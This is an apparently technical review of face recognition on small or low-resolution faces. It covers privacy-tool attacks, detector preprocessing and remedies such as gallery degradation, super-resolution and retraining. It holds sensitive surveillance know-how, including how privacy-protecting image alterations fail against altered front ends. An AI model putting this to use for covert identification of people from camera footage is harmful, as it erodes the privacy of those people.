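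The results so far concern attempts to avoid being matched. Some tools instead attempt impersonation, which means making a photograph match another person. For these, the front end made no consistent difference once the thresholds were calibrated. With the copied thresholds, AMT-GAN's success rate fell from 30.2% on whole images to 17.4% on aligned crops. With calibrated thresholds, the rates were 14.1% and 12.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. DiffAM did 8.1 points better with aligned crops, mostly because of MobileFace.

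A low threshold makes impersonation look easier and avoiding a match look harder, so the copied values distort the results for the two tasks in opposite directions. Many of the main published results are for impersonation, where the thresholds are a bigger problem than the face scale. At the copied thresholds, the researchers' version of DiffAM succeeded 31.6% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the published version, and they could explain only a small part of that gap.

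SSM-Attack is the researchers' own method, and another venue was still reviewing it when they wrote the preprint. Their correction lowers SSM-Attack's score much less than MI-FGSM's, so SSM-Attack looks better by comparison. The size of MI-FGSM's loss is also uncertain, because it lost 56% of its success in the first set of files but 36% in a second set made with each network's standard preprocessing.

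### Earlier tests of image size and face detectors

Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, had already found that a privacy tool's success depended on image size. They altered the gallery photographs but not the probes, and searched with two commercial services, Amazon Rekognition and Microsoft Azure Face. The table gives the share of probes for which the service found the right person. The full-size results use the strongest setting tested.

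| Service and measure | Standard photographs, unaltered | Standard photographs, altered | Full-size photographs, unaltered | Full-size photographs, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, ranked first | 93.7% | 0.6% | 89.0% | 11.0% |
| Amazon, among the top 50 | 95.4% | 2.4% | 98.5% | 32.5% |
| Microsoft, ranked first | 90.5% | 0.1% | 86.0% | 0.0% |

Protection against Amazon's service looked almost complete with standard photographs, but with full-size ones the service still found the correct match in its top 50 results for about a third of the people. Cherepanova and colleagues attribute the difference to detection, alignment and resizing, which affect large images more. The full-size test covered only 10 people, compared with 100 in the standard test, so its figures are less certain.

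Another test used small probes like those from a security camera, and Amazon's top-50 rate fell from 32.5% to 19%. Small faces are harder to match anyway, so without a result for small probes and unaltered gallery photographs, the test can't show how much of the drop was due to the tool.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest independent evidence on front ends. The study tested three alteration methods and seven face detectors using 3,000 photographs of 300 people. The success rate was close to 100% when the recognition system used the same detector as the privacy tool, but fell to as little as 22% when the detectors differed. Changing the interpolation method made little difference.

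The results also show that the success rate can change little even when similarity changes a lot. In one pairing of detectors, the average similarity between altered photographs and their originals rose from −0.58 to 0.56, but the success rate fell only from 100% to 96%.

Croft and colleagues left out alignment, and their detectors' boxes differed in position as well as size, so the experiment doesn't isolate face scale. Overlap between two detectors' boxes explained only about 15% of the variation in the loss. The study supports the point that a front end can change the result, but it does not replicate the comparison of whole images with aligned crops.

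No other team appears to have published a replication of the 2026 preprint or a reply to it. Parlayıcı and colleagues say they will release their measurement code, which would let others re-score existing altered files without making new ones.

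## Reducing the failure and what each remedy costs

An operator who finds high error rates at some face sizes can change the camera, the gallery photographs, the probe or the network. Changing the network is usually the most disruptive, because the operator must then recompute every gallery embedding and set a new threshold, so the other remedies come first.

### Refusing faces that are too small

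The simplest remedy is a minimum face size. If the eyes are too few pixels apart in the original photograph, the system rejects the face and prompts for another picture.

The international standards relevant to the limit are ISO/IEC 39794-5, which covers face images exchanged between systems, such as passport portraits, and ISO/IEC 29794-5, which covers face image quality. Operators should take the required eye distance from the current editions, but a limit meant for portraits is a poor guide for street cameras. The European camera standard described earlier specifies one pixel per 4 mm of face, or about 16 pixels between the eyes. Operators cannot tell from any of these standards where a particular network starts to fail, so their own test grid is a better basis for the limit.

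Refusing a face doesn't produce a match, so how well this remedy works depends on how many pictures the operator can retake. In the constructed grid described earlier, a 28-pixel probe failed against a sharp gallery 4% of the time, and a 14-pixel probe failed 45% of the time. Suppose again that 20% of the probes are 14 pixels wide and the rest are 28.

| Treatment of the 14-pixel faces | Enrolled people the system fails to match |
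|---|---|
| Compared anyway | 12.2% |
| Refused, none retaken | 23.2% |
| Refused, half retaken at 28 pixels | 13.6% |
| Refused, all retaken at 28 pixels | 4.0% |

In this example, the operator has to retake about 57% of the refused faces to break even. That may be easy at a door, where a screen can display a prompt to step closer, but it is impossible with recorded footage. Going from 14 to 28 pixels requires halving the distance to the camera or doubling the focal length of the lens.

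Refusing low-resolution probes can still make sense when a wrong match is worse than no match, as in an investigator's search, which always returns a candidate. The operator also needs to check for blur, which a pixel limit alone would miss.

### Reducing the gallery photographs

If nobody can retake the probe, the operator can remove detail from the gallery. The software shrinks each gallery photograph until the face is about as wide as the one in the probe, enlarges it to the network's input size and computes a new embedding. The probe and gallery embeddings then come from faces with similar detail, so the missing detail should affect both in similar ways.

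Abdollahi Aghdam and colleagues tried this on SCface after widening the face boxes by a factor of 1.3. They reduced the gallery portraits to 32, 48 or 64 pixels, depending on the probe's distance from the camera. The table gives the rank-one identification rate for the same two networks as before.

| Distance | Gallery reduced to | 50 layers, sharp gallery | 50 layers, reduced gallery | 100 layers, sharp gallery | 100 layers, reduced gallery |
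|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 metres | 32 pixels | 23.23% | 33.38% | 60.62% | 75.08% |
| 2.6 metres | 48 pixels | 77.54% | 80.62% | 96.15% | 97.69% |
| 1.0 metre | 64 pixels | 93.23% | 95.23% | 99.38% | 99.69% |

At 4.2 metres, the 100-layer network found the right person for 94 more of the 650 probes. All eight networks improved at this distance, by between 3 and 17 percentage points. At 1 metre, none gained more than 2 points and one got slightly worse.

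The reduced portraits probably still had more detail than the most distant probes. *Meet-in-the-middle* (Grm, Özata and colleagues, 2023) gives the average size of the crops at 4.2 metres as 22 by 29 pixels, not 32 by 32. Massoli and colleagues' results on IJB-B suggest that a gallery face slightly larger than the probe may even be the better choice. The table gives the share of mated pairs that their original network accepted at a false match rate of 0.1%.

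| Smaller face | Other face 16 pixels | 24 pixels | 32 pixels | 64 pixels | 256 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 24.4% | 18.3% | 9.0% | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| 24 pixels | – | 60.2% | 65.4% | 60.4% | 57.4% |
| 32 pixels | – | – | 77.0% | 80.5% | 80.1% |

A 16-pixel face matched best with another 16-pixel face, but a 24-pixel face matched best with a 32-pixel one. For a 32-pixel face, reducing the other photograph to the same size gave worse results than leaving it sharp. An operator should therefore try several gallery sizes rather than assume that equal sizes work best.

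These figures also depend on a separate threshold for each pairing. The separate thresholds matter because lowering the resolution of the gallery photographs can raise similarity scores between different people as well as between photographs of the same person. In Knoche and colleagues' averages, scores between different people rise once both faces are narrower than about 20 pixels, so the remedy becomes dangerous at about the sizes where it helps most.

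In the constructed grid, replacing a sharp gallery with 14-pixel copies would cut the false non-match rate for 14-pixel probes from 45% to 8%, but raise the false match rate from 0.1% to 30%. A threshold strict enough to bring the false match rate back to 0.1% would reject about 88% of mated pairs, so the operator would do better to keep the gallery sharp.

The SCface experiment can't reveal this problem, because a rank-one rate involves no threshold and every probe showed an enrolled person. Anyone who lowers the resolution of gallery photographs should set a new threshold using non-mated pairs reduced in the same way, then check how many mated pairs still pass.

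The method also requires the original gallery photographs, which some systems don't keep. An operator who prepares three reduced sizes has to store four embeddings per photograph, including one from the sharp original, and needs a reliable measure of the probe's captured size to choose among them.

### Enlarging the probe with super-resolution

Super-resolution uses a neural network to enlarge the small face and add fine detail, which ordinary interpolation doesn't do. Developers typically shrink sharp photographs and train the network to reconstruct the originals from the smaller copies.

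Many different sharp images of faces shrink to the same small image, so the network has to pick one when it enlarges the image. For example, a block of four pixels with brightness values 40, 160, 40 and 160 shrinks to a single pixel of 100, and so does a block of four pixels that are all 100. The network uses that pixel and its neighbours to produce the pattern that best fits the faces it was trained on. The result may include a sharp eyelid or wrinkle that the person doesn't have, which the face matcher then uses as evidence of identity.

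Super-resolution can improve recognition of artificially reduced faces. *Assessing the usefulness of super-resolution algorithms for cross-resolution face recognition* (2018) compares three super-resolution methods with bicubic enlargement, using four face recognition networks. On LFW probes reduced to 24 or 32 pixels, most of the methods improved accuracy, in one case by more than 10% at 24 pixels. The benefit shrank quickly at larger sizes.

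On SCface's real surveillance pictures, the best of the three methods was only slightly better than bicubic enlargement on average, and the other two almost always made results worse. The study attributes the difference to the use of artificially reduced images, which poorly imitate what a distant camera records. All three methods are now old, and none was designed specifically for faces.

Massoli and colleagues found larger losses when they applied super-resolution to two sets of naturally small faces. The table gives the rank-one identification rate on TinyFace and accuracy on QMUL-SurvFace pairs.

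| Test | Original network, unprocessed faces | Original network, super-resolution | Retrained network, unprocessed faces | Retrained network, super-resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyFace | 45.2% | 26.0% | 58.6% | 44.8% |
| QMUL-SurvFace | 56% | 55% | 72% | 61% |

Super-resolution may have removed some information about identity because its developers had optimised it for appearance. Both photographs in these tests are small, so the results don't directly show what happens when only the probe needs enlarging.

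Grm and colleagues tested super-resolution on the SCface probes from 4.2 metres. They trained a super-resolution network on 3 million photographs, all of faces, and used it to enlarge the probes by a factor of two, four or eight. Their best face recognition network ranked the right person first for 74.61% of probes without super-resolution. The rate was 73.07% with twofold enlargement, 60.92% with fourfold and 52.92% with eightfold. They think the larger factors amplified noise and other camera artefacts.

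One remedy is to blur each probe at 16 levels, enlarge every version and keep the one that scores highest against the gallery. This recovered the loss and raised the rate with eightfold enlargement to 76.30%, but that is less than 2 points better than using no super-resolution.

Keeping the best of 16 scores also gives a stranger 16 chances to pass the threshold. If each version independently had a 0.1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%. Versions of the same photograph are not independent, so the real increase would be smaller, but the old threshold would still produce more false matches than intended.

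### Combining the two methods

Grm and colleagues then added gallery reduction to super-resolution. Twofold enlargement made the probes about 48 pixels wide, so the researchers reduced the gallery faces to that size. They also damaged the gallery photographs in 11 ways, including noise, motion blur and colour changes, applying up to three in a row. The table shows how the rank-one rate of their best network changed with each added step.

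| Steps so far | Twofold | Fourfold | Eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-resolution of the probe | 73.07% | 60.92% | 52.92% |
| Best of 16 blurred versions | 74.15% | 76.61% | 76.30% |
| Gallery faces reduced to the probe's new size | 86.61% | 80.00% | 76.61% |
| Gallery faces also damaged | 90.00% | 89.69% | 88.00% |

Shrinking the gallery photographs to the size of the enlarged probe added 12.5 points when the probe was enlarged twofold, but almost nothing when it was enlarged eightfold. Eightfold enlargement makes the probe 192 pixels wide, and shrinking the gallery photographs to that size removes no detail that a network with 112-pixel input could have used. Damaging the gallery photographs mattered most at the larger enlargement factors.

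The best version of the method combined scores from all three enlargements and reached 93.53%, or 608 of 650 probes. Much of the improvement came from changes to the gallery, but every row of the table includes super-resolution, so the experiment doesn't show how well those changes would work without it.

Replacing the network made an even bigger difference. Before any of these steps, a 101-layer network trained on about 8 million photographs scored 50.61%, and another trained on the 17 million photographs in Glint360k scored 74.61%. That 24-point difference exceeds the 19 points that the whole procedure then added to the better network. It makes sense for an operator with an old network to test a newer one before building elaborate processing around it.

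The combined method requires a lot of computation. If it allows every ordered sequence of up to three of the 11 kinds of damage, including repeats, each gallery photograph has 11 + 121 + 1,331, or 1,463, damaged versions at each scale. With three scales, a gallery of 10,000 photographs would need nearly 44 million embeddings. A practical system would have to select a few kinds of damage that resemble its own cameras' faults.

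The evidence is also limited to searches for enrolled people in a gallery of 130. Grm and colleagues do not report false match rates, although taking the best score over so many versions would probably raise them considerably. When the method failed, the wrong match often shared the probe's apparent gender, haircut or hair colour, so it could easily convince an investigator who checks the result by eye.

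In *Degrade or Super-Resolve to Recognize?*, Grm, Özata and colleagues (2025) compared gallery degradation, super-resolution and a hybrid of the two on SCface and DroneSURF, a set of drone footage. The hybrid gave the best results for probes of relatively high quality, but degrading the gallery alone worked better for low-quality probes. Super-resolution depends on what the original picture contains, so it is least reliable for low-quality probes, even though they seem to need it most.

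### Training on mixed resolutions

Retraining addresses the cause of the problem, because a network trained only on sharp faces never learns what low-resolution faces have in common with sharp ones. All the methods below produce embeddings that cannot be compared with the old network's, so the operator needs the original gallery photographs to compute new ones for the gallery.

Knoche and colleagues trained networks on several sizes at once with both of the methods described earlier. One mixes sharp and reduced photographs in each batch, and the other pairs a sharp and a reduced copy of each photograph and minimises

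L = L_sharp + L_reduced + 25 · (1 − cos θ)

L_sharp and L_reduced are the usual penalties for naming the wrong person, and θ is the angle between the two copies' embeddings. The last term is zero when the embeddings point in the same direction. A five-branch version compares the sharp copy with reduced copies at several sizes at once. The table gives the training time for one pass through the photographs and the LFW accuracy with one face reduced, except in the full-resolution row.

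| Measure | Original | Mixed batches | Paired copies | Five branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per pass | 2 hours | 2 hours | 4 hours | 20 hours |
| Both faces at full resolution | 99.23% | 99.30% | 97.40% | 95.62% |
| 10 to 40 pixels | 95.89% | 97.78% | 96.98% | 95.51% |
| 5 to 10 pixels | 77.57% | 87.17% | 91.50% | 88.72% |
| 5 pixels | 54.65% | 71.53% | 76.78% | 71.84% |

Mixed batches look like the safest choice, because on LFW they improved accuracy on small faces without extra training time or any loss at full resolution. The LFW results are slightly too favorable, though, since all three retrained networks did worse than the original above 28 pixels when averaged over all five test sets. The five-branch network took five times as long to train and did worse than the paired one at every size in the table.

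The paired network has the clearest trade-off. Averaged over the five sets, its accuracy was about 75% at 7 pixels, almost 25 points above the original network's, but it lost about 8 points at 56 pixels. In a system that handled only these two sizes, the paired network would be more accurate overall if more than about 24% of comparisons involved a 7-pixel face. Few operators would accept 75% accuracy for automatic decisions, so the loss at 56 pixels may matter more in practice than the gain at 7.

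The paired network's cosine distances were also at most about 0.1 at every resolution, so the old threshold of 0.6 would accept all pairs of strangers as matches, even when both photographs were sharp.

A system can avoid the loss on larger faces by keeping both networks and using the original for large probes and the retrained one for small probes. Each network needs its own gallery embeddings and threshold, and a wrong estimate of face size would send the probe to the wrong network.

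### Training a student to imitate a teacher

Massoli and colleagues tried to limit the damage at high resolution by keeping a copy of the original network as a reference. This copy, the teacher, stayed fixed and received full-resolution photographs. The network under training, the student, received either the same photographs or reduced copies. Its loss had two parts:

L = L_identity + 0.1 · ‖f_T − f_S‖²

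L_identity is the penalty for naming the wrong person, f_T is the teacher's embedding of the sharp photograph, and f_S is the student's embedding of its own copy. The student learns to give a small face the same embedding that the teacher gives the sharp version. Training began with full-resolution photographs only, and the share of reduced ones rose steadily to 100%. For each reduced photograph, the program randomly chose one of six widths from 8 to 256 pixels.

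The next table gives rank-one identification rates on IJB-B for probes of different sizes matched against a full-resolution gallery. "Plain retraining" means retraining on reduced photographs without the teacher or the gradual schedule.

| Probe | Original | Plain retraining | Teacher and student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 0.1% | 1.4% | 23.1% |
| 16 pixels | 3.2% | 49.8% | 64.5% |
| 24 pixels | 51.7% | 64.8% | 75.1% |
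| 32 pixels | 76.2% | 68.8% | 81.1% |
| 64 pixels | 86.7% | 72.4% | 83.9% |
| Full resolution | 87.7% | 72.4% | 84.4% |

Plain retraining lowered the full-resolution score by 15 points, while the teacher-student method lowered it by only about 3 and did better on small faces. Massoli and colleagues changed the teacher and the schedule together, so the table doesn't separate their effects.

They consider the loss at high resolution small compared with the gain at low resolution. That is less clear for a watchlist, where the system must also reject people who are not enrolled. At a threshold where 1% of searches for unenrolled people returned a match, the share of enrolled people missed at full resolution rose from 26.8% to 36.4%. For 16-pixel probes it fell from 99.9% to 65.4%, a large improvement, but most enrolled people were still missed.

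### Comparing sharp and small faces in groups of eight

Knoche, Elkadeem and colleagues (2023), in *Octuplet Loss*, fine-tune an existing network instead of training one from the start. Their method builds on the triplet loss, which compares an anchor photograph A with another photograph of the same person, P, and a photograph of a stranger, N:

L_tri = max(0, d(A, P) − d(A, N) + m)

Here d is the Euclidean distance between two embeddings, and m is a margin, set to 25. The embeddings aren't scaled to length one, so these distances can be much larger than cosine distances. If P, the same person, is 30 units from the anchor and N, a stranger, is 40, the loss is 30 − 40 + 25 = 15. The loss reaches zero once N is at least 25 units farther from the anchor than P.

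The octuplet loss adds the average triplet losses for four combinations of sharp and reduced photographs:

L_oct = L_hhh + L_hll + L_lhh + L_lll

The letters stand for high and low resolution, in the order anchor, same person, stranger.

| Term | Anchor | Same person | Stranger | Comparisons it trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hhh | Sharp | Sharp | Sharp | Two sharp faces |
| hll | Sharp | Reduced | Reduced | Sharp face with small ones |
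| lhh | Reduced | Sharp | Sharp | Small face with sharp ones |
| lll | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Two small faces |

Each group can involve eight images: two photographs of the same person (the anchor and one other), each in sharp and reduced form, and four photographs of strangers. For each term, the program chooses the stranger whose embedding is closest to the anchor's, because more distant strangers often contribute no loss. This method can pick a mislabelled photograph, and Knoche and colleagues rely on large batches to limit the harm.

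In every term, the photograph of the same person and the photograph of the stranger are either both sharp or both reduced. If only one were reduced, the network could tell them apart by resolution and learn nothing about identity. The lll term also pushes reduced photographs of different people apart, which counteracts the clustering that makes pairs of poor images dangerous.

Octuplet training raised FaceTransformer's accuracy on XQLFW from 87.88% to 95.12%, which cut errors on the 6,000 pairs from about 727 to 293. Accuracy on ordinary LFW did not fall (99.70% before, 99.73% after). In his dissertation, Knoche calls octuplet training the most effective of his four training methods.

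Fine-tuning takes modest computing time. On one graphics card, it took 2 hours for a small MobileNetV2, 18 hours for a ResNet-50 and 34 hours for FaceTransformer. The reduced training photographs were 7, 14 or 28 pixels wide.

XQLFW's low-quality images are largely produced by artificial degradation, and its accuracy measure uses a threshold fitted to the benchmark itself. An operator should therefore test the fine-tuned network on real low-quality photographs and report its false match rate separately for pairs of small faces.

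### Correcting only the poor images

Dilaver and Riggan try to protect performance on sharp faces by leaving the original network's weights unchanged. They insert small trainable modules, called adapters, into some layers of a vision transformer and train them on low-quality faces. The adapter's correction is added to the layer's normal calculation in proportion to

0.75 · (1 − q)

where q is a quality score between 0 and 1 from a separate program. A good photograph with a score of 0.9 receives the correction at a strength of 0.075, and a poor one with a score of 0.2 receives it at 0.6. The same network can thus treat the two differently.

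The training also accounts for photographs that are too poor to recognise. Most modern training methods require a photograph to match its own person better than anyone else by a set margin. Dilaver and Riggan compare each embedding with the centre of its own person's embeddings and with the centres for the most similar other people. When training on poor images, they require a larger margin for faces that are clearly closest to their own centre and almost none for highly ambiguous ones. This should keep unrecognisable images from dominating what the adapter learns.

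Dilaver and Riggan report gains on TinyFace and QMUL-SurvFace, as well as on the mixed-quality IJB-B and IJB-C. In TinyFace and QMUL-SurvFace, both photographs are poor, and they switch off the quality adjustment because the scores hardly vary. The results on these two datasets therefore provide little evidence about comparing a small probe with a sharp portrait. In such a pair, the probe would receive nearly the full correction and the portrait almost none, so a tester would need to check that their embeddings remain comparable.

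The quality program adds a calculation for every photograph. If it mistakenly gives a high score to a smooth, enlarged picture of a tiny face, the network will barely correct that picture.

### Choosing a remedy from the test results

The table lists a suggested starting point for each pattern of errors. The operator should rerun the whole grid after applying any remedy, because most of these methods improve some cells but worsen others.

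| Pattern in the test | Remedy to try first | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Small probes fail, and the operator can retake them | Minimum face size, closer position or longer lens | Share of refused faces successfully retaken |
| Small probes rank strangers above the right person in a sharp gallery | Gallery reduced to the probe's size or slightly larger | False match rate at a newly set threshold |
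| Both faces are small and strangers match | Refuse such comparisons; if that is impossible, octuplet fine-tuning | False match rate for pairs of small faces |
| Small probes still fail after gallery reduction | A newer network, then octuplet or teacher-student training | Errors on sharp faces |
| Searches return people who are not enrolled | Stricter threshold or agreement between several networks | Share of enrolled people missed |
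| Errors rise when only the probe's crop scale changes | One front end for probe and gallery, then a network with keypoint-based position encoding | Errors with realistic landmark mistakes |
| Captured faces do worse than shrunken ones of the same width | Better focus, lighting or shutter speed | Captured faces from the same camera |
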